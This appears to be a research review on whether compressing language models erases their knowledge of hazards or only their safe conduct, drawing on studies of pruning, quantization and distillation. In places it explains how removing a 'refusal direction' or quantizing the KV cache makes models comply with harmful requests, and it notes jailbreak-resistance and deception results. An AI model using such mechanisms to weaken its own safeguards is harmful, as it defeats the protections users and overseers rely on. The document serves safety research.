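Some of these changes are noise. Storing the weights at 16 bits barely alters a network, yet 58 classes changed significantly, and about 50 in 1,000 would do so by chance. The most common answer also changed on 2,019 images, nearly as many as after deleting half of the weights (2,193). Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, which probably explains most of these changed answers. The damage at 90% pruning is much too large to explain this way.

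It is less clear that the affected images were rare. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected ones, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images also more often showed several objects or required a fine distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab. Even the intact networks classified only 40% of them correctly. Pruning changed the answers on hard images, but these need not be rare, since a photograph of a common dog can be hard if it is badly labeled.

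Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested rarity more directly. They trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the networks wrongly called men blond 49.5% more often, compared with 6.3% more often for women. They concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes".

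That comparison concerns men who are not blond, though, and they are common in the data. The rare group is blond men, so the more relevant error is failing to recognize them as blond. The published figures imply the following:

| | Recognized before pruning | Recognized after pruning | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 37.4% | 32.1% | 5.3 | 86% |
| Blond women | 80.9% | 73.2% | 7.7 | 90% |

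The rare group lost fewer percentage points but a larger share of what the networks originally got right. Whether rare material loses more can therefore depend on whether one measures the absolute or the relative loss, and the same ambiguity affects the evidence from language models.

### Why a small group might lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, worked out a mathematical reason to expect uneven damage. For any group of examples, they derived an upper limit on how much pruning can increase the network's error:

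increase in error ≤ G × d + ½ × C × d² + smaller terms

Here d is how far pruning moves the weights. G measures how steeply the group's error changes as the weights move, and C measures how sharply that slope can change.

Small groups tend to have a larger G. Training settles where the slope of the total error is zero, but each group's slope need not be zero as long as they cancel out. If one group supplies 90% of the examples and another supplies 10%, the small group's slope has to be nine times as steep for the two to balance. The same change in the weights can then raise the small group's error much faster.

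C tends to be larger when the network gives two answers similar probabilities. Part of the limit on C depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one of the two answers. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A slight disturbance can change the network's answer when p is near 50%, but it takes a larger one when p is near 99%.

The team checked the theory on networks that classified faces by ethnicity. White people appeared in 42% of the images, and people labeled "Others" appeared in 7%. As pruning increased, accuracy stayed stable or rose for White people but dropped drastically for "Others".

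The theory gives an upper bound on the damage, and the actual damage may be much smaller. It also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large language models often stop earlier. Its most useful prediction about harm knowledge may be that compression could remove a warning that was only slightly more probable than an ordinary answer, whether the hazard is rare or common.

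### Moral judgment under low-rank factorization

*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measured something closer to harm. It compressed LLaMA-2 13B with three forms of low-rank factorization (SVD, FWSVD and BASEL) and had each version label short everyday scenarios from ETHICS as "wrong" or "not wrong". The percentage after each method's name below is the sum of the singular values it kept, as a share of the original model's total. A singular value measures how much one component contributes to a table of weights, so a lower percentage means heavier compression. The model saw either no solved examples or a few before answering.

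| Version of LLaMA-2 13B | Correct, no examples | Correct, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| SVD, 70% | 41.9% | 64.8% |
| SVD, 50% | 12.8% | 56.7% |
| SVD, 30% | 5.0% | 53.4% |
| FWSVD, 70% | 37.8% | 77.2% |
| FWSVD, 50% | 13.7% | 51.0% |
| FWSVD, 30% | 6.3% | 41.9% |
| BASEL, 70% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| BASEL, 50% | 13.5% | 59.4% |
| BASEL, 30% | 7.5% | 17.9% |

Without examples, scores fall sharply as compression increases. Something probably went wrong with how the compressed models used the labels. Lost moral knowledge is a poor explanation for a score of 5%, since random guessing would get about half the answers right. The original model also scored barely above chance, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose in this format. Asante and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a weakening of the model's alignment.

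The scores with examples are more informative. Two of the lightly compressed versions beat the original, one by 14 points, although Asante and colleagues write that performance remained below the original's. At heavier compression, every version scored lower than the original, and some fell to about chance or below. So heavy factorization may well damage moral judgment, while light factorization has no consistent effect. The study didn't separate common situations from rare ones, so it can't show which kind of knowledge is lost first.

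### Popular facts can lose a larger share

A direct comparison of common and rare facts in language models suggests the opposite. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They then tested recall of head knowledge (facts about widely mentioned things) and tail knowledge (facts about rarely mentioned things).

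Wu and colleagues' main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions built from 16 types of fact. They ranked the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, then split them into equal head, middle and tail groups. The second test, Head-to-Tail, has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. In both tests, the model had to produce the answer from memory, and a response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere.

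They measured uneven damage with a "relative retention shift":

shift of a group = (retention rate of the group − retention rate of the whole test) × 100

If a model keeps 80% of its overall accuracy but 90% of its accuracy on tail questions, the tail shift is +10 points.

On PopQA, models retained rare (tail) knowledge better than common (head) knowledge in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. With three of the four quantization methods at 4 bits, no group's retention differed from the overall rate by more than 5.3 points. Deleting weights in fixed patterns, such as two of every four, made the effect much stronger, with tail retention 23 to 40 points above the overall rate and head retention 4 to 14 points below it. The models usually still answered head questions best, because they had scored much higher on them before compression.

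Even mild compression also changed many answers. Llama lost 22.3% of its previously correct PopQA answers with GPTQ at 4 bits, 22.6% when Wanda deleted 30% of its weights, and 35.0% when ShortGPT removed 5% of its layers. Across the three models, the mildest setting of each method lost between 7.5% and 56.5% of previously correct answers. The 22.3% loss with 4-bit GPTQ is a reason for caution about the nearly perfect score that von Rad and colleagues found on knowledge tests with the same method and a version of the same model.

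Wu and colleagues' formula for the loss rate divides lost answers by all the questions in a group, but their text describes the rate as the share of previously correct answers that were lost. The text must be right, because the original Llama answered only 26.0% of PopQA questions correctly. It could not have lost correct answers to 35.0% of all the questions, let alone the 99.4% reported for the heaviest pruning. A loss of 22.3% is therefore about 6 in every 100 questions asked.

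The compressed models often gave their newly wrong answers with moderate confidence. Wu and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores so that a score of 0.6 should mean the model is right about 60% of the time. In the three Llama settings above, median confidence in the newly wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 across settings and groups, so a user would see little sign of the loss. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that models often make fluent false statements about rare facts in general when they should express doubt.

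Head-to-Tail is weaker evidence that tail knowledge holds up better. The table shows how many of the 105 combinations fit each description.

| Pattern | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Tail retention higher than head retention | 104 | 82 |
| Tail retention higher than overall retention | 104 | 93 |
| Head retention lower than overall retention | 92 | 49 |
| Larger share of correct answers lost from head than from tail | 93 | 48 |

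### How lucky guesses could favor the tail

Retention rates count every correct answer as knowledge, but some are lucky guesses. If a question asks what sport an obscure athlete plays, "football" will often be right. Such guesses can survive compression because the model keeps giving the same default answer. They also make up a larger share of the correct answers about rare facts, which the model has learned less well.

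Suppose a model answers 50% of head questions and 15% of tail questions correctly, and compression lowers these scores to 40% and 13%. Retention is 80% for the head and 87% for the tail, so tail knowledge seems to hold up better. Now suppose that 5 points of every score, before and after compression, came from guessing:

| | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, all correct answers | 50 | 40 | 80% |
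| Tail, all correct answers | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Head, without guesses | 45 | 35 | 78% |
| Tail, without guesses | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Most of the tail's advantage disappears. If guessing contributed more than 6.25 points, the tail would have lost the larger share of real knowledge. These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the true rate of guessing from the published scores, but the example shows how much guessing can affect the comparison.

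Guessing could also explain why the gap between head and tail does not grow steadily with compression. If compression in the example destroyed all the real knowledge and left only the guesses, retention would be 10% for the head and 33% for the tail. With more damage, the model could no longer guess sensibly, and the gap would close. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ShortGPT. The gap was widest when ShortGPT removed 10–15% of the layers and narrower at 25%.

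In their Head-to-Tail results, the tail kept more of its score than the head in 82 combinations, but the head lost a larger share of its originally correct answers in only 48. So in at least 34 combinations, the tail kept more of its score despite losing at least as large a share of its originally correct answers as the head. This can only happen if the compressed models also got some tail questions right that the originals had got wrong. Pruning and rounding don't teach a model new facts, so many of these new correct answers were probably lucky guesses or answers the original had been close to giving.

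Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With ShortGPT, the gap on PopQA reached 52.7 points for Gemma. If compression had destroyed equal shares of real head and tail knowledge, correct guesses would have to make up more than half of Gemma's original tail score to produce that gap. Some of the tail facts that models learn may be easier to keep, for example because a subject's nationality can be inferred from their name.

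### Facts that few other models know

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, again found that rare facts were more fragile. They rounded the signals that pass through a model, rather than its weights, to 4 bits. With well-tuned settings on four models, perplexity rose by 6–16% and accuracy on trivia questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. When a short passage supplied with the question contained the answer, scores fell by at most 6%, so most of the loss seems to have come from recall rather than reading. Rounding the weights to 4 bits as well did not change the conclusions.

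They judged rarity by how many of the other three models could answer the same question. A model lost an answer six to eight times as often when none of the others could answer the question as when all of them could. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact. This fits Tran and colleagues' account, under which any disturbance should affect answers with thin margins first.

Lucky guesses could distort this result too, but in the opposite direction. A correct answer is more likely to be a fluke when only one model in four gets the question right, and a fluke can easily change when the signals do. But flukes should appear about as often as they disappear, and each model lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as it gained, so much of the loss was real.

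The two studies' results differ partly because they define rarity differently. Page views measure public interest in a subject, while agreement among models measures how hard a fact is to learn. A model may easily guess which country an obscure village is in but fail to learn a famous actor's little-known middle name. Hooker and colleagues' work on images raised the same problem, because the images whose classifications changed were hard and only sometimes rare. The evidence suggests that compression first removes what a model has learned weakly. Rarity is one cause of weak learning, but a subject's popularity is a poor guide to how well a model has learned a fact about it.

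### Is harm knowledge head or tail?

These experiments used photographs, trivia and moral labels, and none measured knowledge of what hurts people. Applying their results to harm therefore requires deciding which facts knowledge of harm resembles.

The danger of idling a car in a garage could count as either head or tail knowledge. It belongs in the head by page views, because carbon monoxide and cars are popular subjects. But few texts describe someone waiting for the heater in an attached garage, which would put it in the tail, even though everyone who drives should know the danger.

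A model could still infer the danger from common facts, but only if it retains every fact the inference needs. If an answer depends on three facts and each has an independent 90% chance of surviving compression, all three survive only 73% of the time. Well-known facts about carbon monoxide probably have a better than 90% chance, and a model may be able to infer the same warning in more than one way.

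Sodium bromide is a much clearer case of rare knowledge. Few people write about eating it, and a model relying on chemistry alone would predict that it can safely replace table salt. If compression removes weakly held knowledge first, a model should lose the warning about bromide in food well before the warning about the car in the garage.

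## The view that models keep the knowledge but stop acting on it

On this view, compression damages safe conduct before it damages knowledge. A compressed model might still answer correctly that sodium bromide is poisonous, but no longer mention this to someone looking for a salt substitute. UniComp offers some support, since quantizing Llama with GPTQ left its knowledge score almost intact but more than halved its score for resisting jailbreaks.

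Researchers have worked out this argument almost entirely for refusal, and it is much less clear that it also applies to dangers nobody mentions.

### Why refusal might be easier to damage

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change across that list. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls refusal in many chat models. It can be estimated by comparing the activations for two sets of requests:

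refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Adding this pattern to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. If knowledge is spread over many more directions than refusal is, the same rounding noise could disrupt refusal and leave knowledge almost intact.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations with an average squared size of 1, and rounding adds noise with an average squared size of 0.01:

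| | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 4,000 dimensions | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Refusal direction, if its signal is faint | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Refusal direction, if its signal is average | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

In the second row, the noise is as strong as the signal, so refusal becomes unreliable. Perplexity depends on all the activations, so it would hardly change. As the third row shows, relying on a single direction makes refusal fragile only if the signal in that direction is also unusually weak. Xu and colleagues prove this, but they did not measure how weak the signal is. Their estimate that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable comes from assuming that its signal is 100 to 1,000 times weaker than average.

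They also offer an explanation for why refusals can disappear suddenly. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds a threshold. If the signal is above the threshold by a margin m, and the noise has a typical size s, then

chance that a refusal disappears = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step and therefore the noise. With a margin of 3, noise of size 1 removes 0.1% of refusals, noise of size 2 removes 7%, and noise of size 4 removes 23%.

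This formula can never give more than 50%, because random noise is as likely to strengthen the signal as to weaken it. Some of the models that Xu and colleagues tested lost over 90% of their refusals, so something more systematic than random noise must have affected them.

### The refusal direction in pruned and quantized models

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They quantized the models with AWQ and an 8-bit method, and pruned half the weights with Wanda or by magnitude. For Wanda, they used either harmful requests with refusals or general instructions as calibration data.

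Chhabra and Khalili found that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. They then measured how closely it matched the original direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was at least 0.99 for quantized models and between 0.34 and 0.90 for pruned models. They conclude that the shift in pruned models explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does.

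Their own figures for the pruned models fit that explanation poorly. The last two columns show how often each model answered harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, first for plain requests and then for requests with added text designed to defeat refusal.

| Version | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests answered | Adversarial requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | – | 16% | 9% |
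| Wanda, safety data | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, general data | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | – | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, safety data | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, general data | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

In both models, using safety data moved the refusal direction further than general data did, yet the model kept more of its refusals. Two of the Llama 2 versions have almost the same similarity, 0.34 and 0.35, but one answered 60% of plain harmful requests and the other 17%. Part of the apparent shift may come from the method. For each model, the team chose the layer and word position where the direction worked best, and in Llama 2 pruning changed the best position, so the low similarity scores come from comparing directions taken from different places.

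A cosine similarity of 0.99 doesn't prove that refusal is intact, because the measure ignores how strong the signal is. Chhabra and Khalili rely on earlier research for the claim that quantized models stay safe, but UniComp's result for GPTQ is a clear exception.

Their repair is better evidence for the view. They took the original model's refusal direction and slightly strengthened it in one layer of the pruned model:

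new weights = W + α × r × rᵀ × W

Here W is a table of weights in that layer, r is the original refusal direction and α is 0.01 or 0.02. With this change, models answered up to 41% fewer harmful requests. Llama 2 pruned with general data answered about 14% of adversarial requests, down from 24%, while the original model answered 9%. For magnitude pruning, the rate on plain requests fell only from 60% to about 48%. A few results did not change, and one got slightly worse.

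The repair adds no facts about harm, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the lost refusals. However, the team checked for side effects with general benchmarks rather than with harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repaired models may simply refuse more requests of every kind.

### Rounding a model's memory of the conversation

A chatbot uses all the earlier text each time it produces a word. To avoid processing that text again, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token at every layer. In a long conversation, this KV cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often quantize it.

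Quantizing the key-value cache leaves the model's weights at full precision, so it cannot erase knowledge stored in them. If the model behaves less safely afterwards, the damage must be in how it processes the text in its context. Cache quantization is therefore a good way to test whether a model can keep its knowledge of harm but stop acting on it.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Most of the prompts were harmful requests or harmless ones that resemble them, and 541 tested whether models follow formatting instructions. A classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal, and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 200 replies. The main measure was the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

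No level of rounding was safe for every model. Refusal rates began to fall sharply at 6 bits in Qwen 2.5 7B and at 4 bits in Mistral 7B, but only at 2 bits in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models tended to keep refusing at lower precision, though Qwen 2.5 72B still lost 98% of its refusals at 2 bits. Refusals also fell in standard serving software, where Qwen 7B lost 30% of them in one common 8-bit format.

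According to Xu and colleagues, perplexity does not reveal these collapses. That is true of some models and badly wrong for others, as their results on 520 harmful requests show:

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, before → after | Requests refused, before → after | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 5.2 → 5.4 | 63% → 62% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 3-bit | 5.3 → 6.7 | 92% → 75% | 20% |
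| DeepSeek 7B, 3-bit | 6.9 → 62 | 94% → 48% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3-bit | 6.4 → 31 | 93% → 96% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit | 6.5 → 44,985 | 99% → 10% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2-bit | 7.7 → 2,589 | 99% → 8% | 92% |

Mistral is the team's leading example of a silent failure because it lost 15% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But its overall refusal rate hardly changed. The figures imply that it stopped refusing 50 requests and started refusing 44 others. This made Mistral less predictable, which matters to anyone relying on a particular refusal, but not much more likely to help with harm.

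Qwen and Gemma had perplexities in the thousands, meaning they could barely predict ordinary text, so their lost refusals don't show that conduct fails first. Even at 6 bits, Qwen's success at following formatting instructions had fallen from 70% to 17%. At 4 bits it refused 97% of the harmless prompts but only 10% of the harmful requests in the table, which looks more like general breakdown than a change in willingness.

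The most convincing case for this view is Yi, which Xu and colleagues do not single out. When quantized to 3 bits, it refused far fewer harmful requests, while its refusal rate for harmless ones stayed at 2%. Its perplexity rose by about a quarter, enough for a careful operator to notice but far too little to suggest that the model was broken. But none of the five prompt sets tests knowledge, so nobody knows how much of Yi's knowledge remained usable.

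### Why models differ, and what restores refusal

The most likely reason for the large differences between models is how rounding works. As in the earlier four-weight example, the largest number in a group sets the rounding step for the whole group. In the cache, a few positions in each list, called channels, can hold much larger numbers than the rest. If refusal depends on the channels with smaller numbers, sharing a step with the larger ones can stop the model from refusing.

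Xu and colleagues tested this by giving each channel its own rounding step in the layer where rounding removed the most refusals. The share of refusals lost fell from 33% to 4% in DeepSeek, but only from 69% to 31% in Qwen 7B, which suggests that refusal in that model depends partly on the large channels themselves.

These comparisons led to different repairs for different models. For Gemma at 2 bits, using a separate step for every 64 channels cut the loss of refusals from 92% to 3%. For Qwen at 4 bits, keeping the cache of the first two layers at full precision cut it from 90% to 2% and used 7% more memory. Across the eight models that had lost a substantial share of refusals, the repairs undid 52–98% of the loss. Because the weights never changed, these results show that refusals can disappear and return without any change in stored knowledge. They don't show that refusal was especially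 fragile, because a repair that lowers Qwen's perplexity from such an extreme level presumably restores its other abilities too.

The team also measured the rounding error along the refusal direction. This error was 8.2 times larger in Qwen than in Mistral, but most of the difference came from Qwen's total error, which was 4.5 times larger.

### When compression makes models refuse more

Mild compression can have the reverse effect. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning with Wanda made chat models more resistant to jailbreaks without retraining. Models that were safer to begin with benefited more. The team attributed the improvement partly to sharper attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the others. *Compressed but Compromised?* found that pruning 10–30% of the weights, or quantizing to as few as 4 bits, also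 increased resistance, while heavier compression reduced it.

This counts against the idea that compression always damages safe behavior first, but it doesn't necessarily mean that compressed models judge danger better. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 77% of the requests in one harmful set, up from 65%, but it also refused 30% of harmless prompts, up from 8%. It would look safer on a test containing only harmful requests, even though it has become worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

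### A before-and-after test of physical safety

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, designed a way to quantize models without losing the effects of safety training. Their method adjusts the model before rounding by minimizing

loss = distance from the safety-trained model − α × distance from the model before that training

with α set to 0.75. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the original, and the second pushes it away from what the original was before it learned to behave safely. The second distance covers only the 500 possible next words on which those two models disagree most. Other methods make the repair at different points. *Q-resafe* (2025) patches a model after quantization, and *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization itself to restore safety that further training had weakened.

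The results of Wee and colleagues are more useful here than the method, because they include something close to a direct test of harm knowledge. SafetyBench is a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories. One of them, Physical Health, covers physical safety in practical situations such as emergencies. The team rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than the 4-bit methods in UniComp. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

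| Version | Physical Health | Privacy and Property | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 |
| OSTQuant, the best standard method | 70.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Wee and colleagues' method | 70.6 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| QuaRot | 64.7 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| Simple rounding | 41.8 | 24.9 | 37.5 |

Simple rounding left all five models in the study with a Physical Health score of 40–42%, so guessing would probably score about 40%. If so, OSTQuant kept about 90% of Llama's above-chance score and QuaRot about 73%. OSTQuant also kept 87% of Llama's above-chance score on MMLU. Knowledge of physical safety therefore seems to have declined roughly as much as general knowledge, and the choice of quantization method made a large difference.

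The new method raised the Privacy and Property score by more than eight points. It barely changed the Physical Health score, which moved by between −1.1 and +1.5 points in the two Llama 2 models and Qwen2 7B. Strengthening the effects of safety training therefore did little for knowledge of physical danger. This supports treating the two as separate, but it does not establish which fails first. When the team also tested Qwen2 7B for jailbreak resistance, they found that most standard methods had reduced its SafetyBench score, its resistance, or both.

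### Noticing is not refusing

All of this evidence concerns requests that a model should refuse or questions explicitly about safety. The user with the cold car makes a harmless request. Researchers find the refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so there is little reason to expect a question about a heater to activate it.

Other behaviors may not change along with refusal, either. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that instruction following, refusal and willingness to deceive deteriorated independently under quantization, with deception more sensitive than refusal. A model could therefore stop giving warnings while still refusing everything it should, or the reverse.

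The signal-to-noise argument might still apply. When the question is about something else, the model's signal for carbon monoxide is probably weaker than many others, and rounding could obscure it, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Even uncompressed models often fail to act on dangers they recognize, as in Alt's tests with a robot arm. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed hazards in 30 simulated kitchens, such as a phone in a sink where a robot was about to wash a knife. As a safety judge, each of eleven models looked at the scene and reported any hazard. As the robot, the same model chose the next action in a household task and was supposed to deal with the hazard first. A report counted only if it described the right hazard, so a model could not score well by always reporting one.

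| Model, with a text description of the scene | Named the hazard | Dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples) | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the right next action 81% of the time when there was no hazard, so poor planning doesn't explain the gap. For misused appliances, it named 76% of the hazards but dealt with under 1%. When a second copy of the model acted as judge and passed on its findings, the robot dealt with 71% of them. It had evidently been able to fix these hazards but had not used what it knew while pursuing its task. With fire hazards, however, adding the judge lowered the same model's success rate from 71% to 44%. Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the team had placed none.

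SafetyALFRED shows that a model can know about a hazard and still fail to act on it, as this view requires. It does not show that compression causes this failure, because it compares two tasks rather than a compressed model with its original. The finding also makes failures in compressed models harder to interpret, since a 4-bit model that ignores a hazard may be doing just what the original did.

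### Separating lost knowledge from lost conduct

The deciding experiment would present the same hazards to the original and compressed models in two forms. The first would be a direct question about the danger, such as whether it is safe to idle a car in an attached garage. The second would be a practical question that doesn't mention the danger, such as how long the engine needs to run in that garage before the heater blows warm. If compression removes knowledge, the compressed model should do worse than the original on both. If the compressed model keeps the knowledge but stops acting on it, it should still answer the direct question correctly but no longer give a warning when answering the practical one.

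Tracking individual hazards would be better than comparing average scores, because the direct questions are easier and might hide a partial loss of knowledge. Suppose the original model answers the direct question correctly and gives the warning for 200 hazards, and the compressed model omits the warning for 60 of them. If the compressed model still answers the direct question correctly for 48 of those 60, then up to 80% of the lost warnings are failures to act on knowledge it still has. The other 12 may reflect lost knowledge, unless the model answers correctly when the question is reworded.

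Each hazard would also need a harmless counterpart, such as a car idling in an open driveway, to catch models that call everything dangerous. Researchers would also have to alter the original model slightly, or sample its answers more than once, to learn how many warnings appear or disappear by chance. Mistral lost 50 refusals but gained 44 new ones, which shows how easily ordinary instability can look like a loss. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a complementary approach, which compares how models represent danger internally at different levels of quantization. That could reveal whether a compressed model that gives no warning represented the hazard at all.

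## The view that a student learns only what its training examples show

Quantization and pruning start from the original model, so its knowledge that car exhaust is dangerous survives unless the method deletes the weights that encode it or rounds them badly. In distillation, the student is usually a separate network that becomes more like the teacher only through its training examples, so by default the knowledge does not carry over.

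Some students, such as the Minitron models, start as pruned copies of their teacher, so they may keep knowledge that their training examples don't show. Any student may also infer some dangers from common facts. The view is therefore most plausible for facts that a student can't easily infer, such as the danger of eating sodium bromide, and for habits such as mentioning a hazard that nobody asked about.

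### Distillation as a lossy projection

Wang (2026) makes the most general version of this argument in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*. Papers on distillation usually report that the student scores about as well as the teacher on some main measure. This doesn't show that the student has kept the teacher's other abilities, though readers tend to make that inference, which Wang calls the retention assumption. Two models can get the same score and still differ in how confident they are, which requests they refuse, or how they handle rare cases.

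Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. A model's reply has many observable properties, such as whether it is correct and whether it mentions a hazard, but training and testing cover only a few of them. A student can match the teacher on those few and differ on all the rest, much as two differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow.

An off-metric loss is a difference between teacher and student that the main measure misses. Wang defines it for a particular ability c:

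Δ_c(T, S; D_c) = average over prompts x in D_c of d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))

Here T is the teacher and S is the student. D_c is a set of prompts on which the ability matters, φ_c is an observable feature of a model's reply, and d_c measures how much that feature differs between the teacher and the student.

For tacit harm knowledge, D_c could be 100 practical questions that each involve an unstated hazard. Let φ_c be 1 if the reply mentions the hazard and 0 if it doesn't, and let d_c be the absolute difference. Suppose the teacher mentions the hazard on 80 questions and the student on 55, with 50 in common. Only the teacher mentions it on 30 questions and only the student on 5, so the loss is 35/100, or 0.35, even though the two models' MMLU scores could be identical.

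The student's five extra warnings count toward this "loss" even though they are improvements. Wang accepts that a student may usefully differ from its teacher, and asks researchers to write a short "Distillation Loss Statement" identifying which differences matter.

The argument proves that a hidden loss is possible, but only experiments can show how often one occurs. Wang cites several experiments, including a study of distilled programming models whose behavior differed from their teachers' by up to 62% in ways that accuracy scores had not captured. None of the nine kinds of loss on Wang's list concerns unstated hazards. The two closest are changes in which requests a model refuses and the loss of rare material.

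### How often a hazard comes up

If a hazard arises in a share r of all prompts, and engineers pick n prompts at random, then

chance that no prompt involves the hazard = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For a hazard that arises in 1 prompt in 10,000, this gives:

| Number of prompts | Expected prompts with the hazard | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 15,000 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.007 |

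If there were 200 hazards of this kind, a set of 5,000 prompts would miss about 121 of them, and a set of 50,000 would miss about one. Large training sets therefore seem to solve the problem.

In practice, the prompts may not teach the student about a hazard. If the teacher gives the warning only half the time the hazard comes up, the chance that 50,000 prompts produce no warning rises from 0.007 to 0.08. One example may also not be enough to learn from. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached their full capacity after seeing each fact 1,000 times. Most importantly, engineers don't pick prompts at random from everyday life. If they use only math problems, hazards almost never come up, and adding more problems of the same kind doesn't help.

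However, the calculation treats each hazard separately. A student that has seen warnings about 100 other hazards may have learned to look for new ones, and some experiments suggest that a teacher's traits can pass to a student even through unrelated data.

### Learning the teacher's mistakes

What a student learns from its teacher also depends on what it could have learned without one. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 small networks to separate the two. In most of the experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, so the student could in principle become a perfect copy.

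The team compared these students with controls that either learned from the data without a teacher or had a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability. They then measured how much more often the real students agreed with the teacher than the controls did, separately for answers the teacher got right and wrong.

In the language experiments, the networks predicted the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. Distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by up to 10 percentage points, compared with just over 2 points for its correct answers. Students half as wide as the teacher showed the same pattern. In the image experiments, students often learned almost nothing specific to their teacher, and the dummy teacher often produced the most accurate networks.

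Mason-Williams and colleagues see a safety risk in this imbalance, but part of it has a harmless explanation. A network can learn most of the correct answers from the data alone, so a teacher can't increase agreement on them by much. Accuracy also rose slightly in the main language experiment, from 57.4% without a teacher to as much as 58.3% with one.

The same reasoning may extend to warnings, though this is speculative because the experiments used only characters, pictures and sounds. If a warning is missing from the student's other data, the student can learn it only from the teacher, and may do so readily from examples that contain it. But if the teacher's examples cover how long to idle the car and never warn about doing so in a garage, the student may learn to omit that warning just as readily.

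### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-studied distilled language models come from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained six existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of these were reasoning examples and the rest covered writing, role-play and other general tasks.

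DeepSeek had used the same samples to train R1 itself, before its final stage of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). According to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this final stage was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. It used a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The students' examples therefore predate this safety training, and the students had no reinforcement learning of their own.

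If students learn only what their training examples show, these students should have become much better at reasoning but not at safety. Their reasoning did improve. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard math competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%.

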